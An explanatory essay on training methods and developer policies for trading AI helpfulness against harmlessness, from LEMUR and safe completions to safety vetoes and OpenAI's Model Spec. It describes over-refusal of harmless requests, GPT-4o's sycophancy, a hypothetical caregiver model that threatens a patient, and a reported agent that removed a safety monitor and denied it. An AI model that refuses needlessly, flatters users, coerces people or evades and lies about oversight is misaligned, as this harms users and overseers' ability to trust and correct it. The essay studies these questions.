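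*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids forcing a compromise during training. It first rewards an agent only for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen, to collect varied behavior. Several teachers then compare short clips of that behavior, and the method trains a separate reward model for each teacher. Next, it trains a set of policies, each on a different weighted sum of the teachers' rewards. It repeats the comparisons and the policy training, and rescores old experience whenever the reward models change.

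If one teacher puts a weight of 0.70 on helpfulness and another puts 0.30, every mixture of the two has a weight from 0.30 to 0.70, so a mixture can be as extreme as the teachers but not more. If the rewards are on a common scale, training that reached the maximum would give B or D, never A or E.

Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR on a simulated lunar lander, two simulated walking robots and a simulated robot arm that closes a drawer. Across both objectives, it came closer than the alternatives to an agent that had the true rewards. The teachers were also simulated, each defined by a set of weights, and the tests involved no language model. LEMUR also varies a teacher's weights slightly from one question to the next to learn more about the separate objectives. A person would find it hard to answer as if they cared a little more about energy use than before, though a program can do this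 easily. Adikari and colleagues report that ordinary comparisons still led to good compromise policies.

Each person can then pick a policy from the finished set. This works when everyone can use a different policy, as with personalized assistants, but a company that releases a single model to everyone still has to decide whose choice to use.

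## Is a balanced average the right goal?

Most of the methods so far compare policies by their average scores, and an average can hide how a policy treats different requests. Suppose a model receives 90 harmless requests and 10 dangerous ones. One policy half-answers all of them, while another fully answers the harmless ones and refuses the dangerous ones. In the table, helpfulness is the average share of a request that the model fulfills, and harmlessness is the share of dangerous material that it withholds.

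| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Half-answers everything | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Answers 90, refuses 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The half-answering policy has even scores, yet the policy that sorts requests dominates it. If A to E had scores on these measures, the sorting policy would dominate all of them except A. The objectives still conflict only over the 10 dangerous requests, since helpfulness can't rise above 0.90 unless the model answers some of them.

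### Telling requests apart

A model that is bad at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones faces a much harsher tradeoff. Suppose it gives each request a suspicion score and refuses everything above a cutoff. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve, and those of dangerous requests follow a curve of the same width centered at a higher score. The developer sets the cutoff so that the model refuses 95% of dangerous requests.

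| Distance between the curves (standard deviations) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95 |
| 1 | 74 |
| 2 | 36 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 |

Moving the curves apart improves both objectives instead of trading one for the other, as moving the cutoff does. Kimi K2.6 refuses legitimate and risky biology prompts at similar rates, which corresponds to a distance of only about 0.3 between the curves. A more permissive cutoff would make the model more helpful, but improving its ability to tell the two kinds of prompts apart would do so at less risk.

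A weighted sum with fixed weights can favor very different responses to different requests. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue otherwise in *SPA*, where they criticize earlier methods for using weights they call context-agnostic. Suppose each response is scored for (helpfulness, harmlessness), and the two weights sum to 1. For a harmless request, a full answer scores (1, 1) and a refusal (0, 1), so the full answer wins whenever helpfulness has any weight. For a dangerous request, a full answer scores (1, 0) and a refusal (0, 1), so the refusal wins whenever the weight on helpfulness is below 0.5. Any helpfulness weight between 0 and 0.5 therefore gives the ideal policy, provided that the reward models recognize which requests are dangerous.

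Varying the weights by request is useful when the harmlessness score doesn't reflect how bad the harm would be. If a reward model gives a zero both to instructions for picking a lock and to instructions for making a nerve agent, a developer could put more weight on harmlessness for chemistry questions. Giving the nerve agent instructions a much lower score would have the same effect. Among the methods described earlier, *Evolutionary Soups* varies its mixture of models by prompt. SPA always ranks harmlessness or honesty above helpfulness, so it doesn't vary the balance, despite the objection to fixed weights.

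### Judging the answer instead of the request

Some requests can't be sorted into benign and malicious, because the same words could come from a professional or an attacker. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI's Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example from o3, a model trained to either comply or refuse. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about remotely igniting pyrogen, a material used in fireworks. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was slightly blunter.

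Their alternative, safe-completion training, changes the balance according to the request. It first teaches the model three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response with

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. A clear or severe violation of OpenAI's policy for that subject gets s = 0, and a mild one gets something in between. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by suggesting a useful and safe alternative.

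If A to E were responses to one prompt, multiplying their scores would give rewards of 0 for A, 0.450 for B, 0.442 for C, 0.425 for D and 0 for E. This rules out both extremes without any weights. It also favors C more than a weighted sum does. Giving B 45% of the time and D otherwise earns an average reward of 0.436, less than the 0.442 from always giving C, even though the mixture has better average scores. The reward applies to each response separately, so a harmless response to one user can't make up for a useless response to another.

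Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximizing helpfulness while strictly adhering to the safety policy, but under their formula the model can still gain from a mild violation. A response with helpfulness h = 1 and safety s = 0.9 earns 0.90, while a fully safe one with h = 0.8 earns 0.80.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusals and one with safe completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe otherwise. Its helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety information scores 2. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two versions were equally safe, and helpfulness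 rose by about half a point. All helpfulness scores exclude unsafe responses.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two versions' responses to prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal version. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Because the two versions differed only in their safety training, this is some of the best evidence that the tradeoff between safety and helpfulness in a large commercial model was partly avoidable.

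The failures also became less serious. Among unsafe responses on the biological prompts, 14.7% from GPT-5 Thinking posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% from o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the drop can't be attributed to safe completions alone. *ALTSTEER* (2026) continues this line of work by keeping the boundary between requests a model answers and those it refuses, while steering the refusals toward explanations and constructive help.

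### Safety as a price

Some risk remains however well a model recognizes danger, and people disagree about how to weigh it. One view is that safety, like any other objective, comes at the expense of others. Refusals also harm people, such as a researcher who can't get help with a vaccine, and a developer who ignores that harm is still making a tradeoff.

An explicit weight on harmlessness relative to helpfulness also makes decisions consistent. Suppose that loosening a model's refusals on medical questions would gain 5 units of helpfulness for each unit of harmlessness lost, while tightening them on chemistry questions would lose 1 unit of helpfulness for each unit of harmlessness gained. Doing both, by one unit of harmlessness each, would leave total harmlessness unchanged and gain 4 units of helpfulness. Such improvements remain possible until the exchange rate is the same everywhere, and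 applying a single weight throughout makes it the same.

The main objection is that averaging lets good performance offset serious harm. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from training models to care for people with dementia. A caregiver model might get a patient to take a pill by threatening them. That conversation could score 8 out of 8 for achieving the care goal while a safe conversation scored 5, so the unsafe one could receive the higher overall score. These scores are illustrative, not measured.

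Training can encourage unsafe behavior even when safety has its own normalized score, as it does under GDPO. Suppose the model produces ten conversations, and the only unsafe one scores 8 for the goal while the other nine score 5. After GDPO normalizes the scores, the unsafe conversation is as far above average on the goal as it is below average on safety, so the two cancel. If it also scores above average on another objective, such as the patient's mood at the end, training would encourage the unsafe conversation.

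The penalty in this example was too small, but setting the right one requires the developer to estimate the harm. For a rare catastrophe, nobody has enough data to say whether the penalty should be ten times or ten thousand times the value of a good answer.

### Safety first

The alternative is to make safety a requirement that can't be traded for other objectives. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version of OpenAI's guidelines for its models, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggested ranking the aims and treating some as vetoes. The model would help people as long as doing so didn't harm humanity. Such a rule is easy to state and check, and it doesn't require a number for every possible harm. It also holds up better against a flawed reward model, because even an inflated helpfulness score can't outweigh a violation.

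Song and colleagues built a veto on safety violations into training. Their method, T²-GRPO, ranks each conversation against the others on five measures of performance. It converts each rank to a number from −1 to 1 and adds the five numbers, for a total between −5 and 5. Any conversation with a safety violation gets −16 instead.

They trained Qwen3.5-9B with a simulated patient, and had Claude Opus 4.7 judge the results on 200 new scenarios:

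| Training method | Care quality (0 to 1) | Conversations with a violation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6 |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8 |
| T²-GRPO without the veto | 0.82 | 6.8 |
| T²-GRPO | 0.82 | 2.1 |

Adding the veto to GDPO prevented most violations and slightly reduced quality. Adding it to the better training method prevented even more violations, with no measurable loss of quality. But a veto during training doesn't prevent every violation, and about one conversation in fifty still contained one. The veto also gives every violation the same reward, −16. If all ten conversations in a group break a rule, training with the veto can't favor the least harmful one, whereas training with the safe-completion reward can.

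SPA always ranks harmlessness above helpfulness, and it does so without human labels. The model writes several responses to a prompt, scores them for harmlessness and helpfulness, and uses them to write an improved one. SPA keeps the prompt only if the improved response scores higher than all the others on both measures and the scores don't vary too much. It then builds training pairs in which the more harmless response is always preferred, and helpfulness only breaks ties.

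Huang, Wang and Zhang define the goal as reaching a threshold for harmlessness before improving helpfulness, but this rule has no threshold. If A to E were five responses to a prompt, the rule would rank E above D, although D is far more useful and almost as safe. The filter makes this less of a problem because the improved response is better on both scores, so the pairs that include it don't sacrifice either objective.

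GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 10. The first two rows below use test prompts of the same kind as the training data, and the third uses a different dataset, WildGuard.

| Model and test | Harmlessness before and after | Helpfulness before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SafeRLHF | 9.62, 9.90 | 5.23, 7.14 |
| Mistral 7B, SafeRLHF | 8.83, 9.76 | 7.53, 8.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on SafeRLHF and tested on WildGuard | 8.22, 9.29 | 6.11, 5.26 |

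SPA improved both objectives on familiar kinds of prompts. On the new dataset it gained harmlessness and lost helpfulness, as one might expect from a rule that puts harmlessness first. With Llama on SafeRLHF, SPA scored 9.90 for harmlessness and 7.14 for helpfulness, while the Self-Criticism method scored 9.65 and 7.68. SPA's result is better only for someone who values a point of harmlessness at more than about 2.2 points of helpfulness.

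That comparison points to the main weakness of putting safety first. Almost every answer carries some risk, so a developer needs a threshold, and a stricter threshold refuses more harmless requests, whether or not anyone calculates how many. In the model whose suspicion curves are two standard deviations apart, raising the refusal rate for dangerous requests from 95% to 99% also raises the rate for harmless ones from 36% to 63%. Out of 100 requests, the model stops an average of 0.4 more dangerous ones and refuses 24 more harmless ones, or 60 harmless refusals for each danger avoided. That could be worthwhile if the danger is a pandemic, but absurd if it is a rude joke.

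### Judgement from principles

A third position is that no weight or threshold fixed in advance can fit every case, so the model should learn why the principles matter and apply them itself. Someone who asks what to do about thoughts of self-harm needs a safe answer, but a standard refusal could leave them feeling dismissed. A good counselor would look at the person's situation, and a capable model might do the same. OpenAI makes a similar case in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), arguing that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand human intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't address.

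The danger is that the model's judgement replaces the user's. In its guidelines, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", saying this risks paternalism or worse (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Under the new guidelines, the model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it.

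Judgement is also harder to check than a threshold, because a developer can count violations of a rule but needs difficult cases to see whether a model has understood a principle. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's guidelines have obvious answers, and so teach little about cases where the values conflict. Developers also can't assume that training has instilled the values they intended. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

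The three positions are easier to combine than their supporters suggest. A developer can forbid a short list of catastrophic harms, weigh ordinary harms against benefits, and leave unclear cases to the model's judgement. The supporters would still disagree about which harms to forbid.

### What developers publish

OpenAI's documents show such a combination. Its clearest account of how it weighs objectives in training came after an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

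According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training uses many reward signals, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. The update it describes added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

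This can happen without anyone lowering a weight. Suppose the main signal has a weight of 1 and the others add up to 0.5, so it makes up 67% of the total weight. Adding another signal with a weight of 0.5 cuts the main signal's share to 50%. OpenAI's account doesn't include the actual weights.

Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests looked good and the users who tried the model liked it, but some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It launched the model and later called this the wrong decision. Plotting candidates on a Pareto front wouldn't have helped, because sycophancy was not one of the scores. OpenAI has since said it will let failures in areas such as honesty, reliability and personality block a launch, as safety failures already could, which turns those objectives into floors.

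The *Model Spec*, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, sets priorities differently. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values in the October 2026 version as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, but the values have no numerical weights. Conflicts between instructions are settled by a chain of command, in which OpenAI sets firm boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits developers set. The Spec ranks the sources of instructions more clearly than it ranks the values. Mowshowitz reports that the red lines didn't change in this version, and that users can explicitly override the rules at the user level. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

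Anthropic's constitution for Claude seems closer to the third position. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action, and thinks the October update widened the difference. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world now publish such documents but have little independent guidance on writing them.

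Neither the safe-completions paper nor the sycophancy account describes training several policies, measuring their front and choosing a point on it. The safe-completions paper comes closest, since its human reviewers picked the response that better balanced helpfulness and safety. But they compared two finished models, and Yuan and colleagues used the results to check the method, not to select a tradeoff. OpenAI may measure fronts internally, but its published accounts describe reward signals, launch requirements and written principles, so outsiders can't tell how much of one objective its models give up for another.

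### Who should choose?

Someone has to set the boundaries, and each candidate has a conflict of interest or a blind spot. Users know what they need, but their choices may harm other people. Application developers know their customers but also want to keep them. The company that trains the model can see the whole range of uses, but it has its own interests. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals, alongside empowering users and preventing serious harm. A company guarding its reputation may put too much weight on harmlessness, because needless refusals rarely make the news, while a company competing for users may put too little weight on it.

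OpenAI tries to leave as many moral judgements as possible to others. In a March 2026 explanation of its approach, it wrote that it doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own. It argued that training them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a reasonable worry, but OpenAI can't avoid moral judgements entirely, because it makes them when it sets firm boundaries and when it chooses the defaults for users who never change anything.

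The public could have a say in both. OpenAI has described the Model Spec as part of a public conversation since first announcing it, and Constantin reports that the company is now asking people where they disagree with the balance. But the company still makes the final decision, and those who respond may not resemble the people the model affects.

Adjustable models remove some of the disagreement. After the sycophancy problem, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI observed that "a single default can't capture every preference". If one person likes blunt criticism and another likes encouragement, an adjustable model can serve both better than any vote or average would, without making anyone else worse off.

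This works less well for harmlessness. Suppose one user puts a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness and another puts 0.1. If both use a single model chosen by the average weight of 0.5, they get B. If each sets a dial instead, the cautious user gets E, which mostly affects only that user. The other gets A, which could help them hurt other people. Capping the weight on helpfulness at 0.75 would give that user B instead. Users' dial settings can't determine where the cap should be, because the people A might harm don't get to set the dial.
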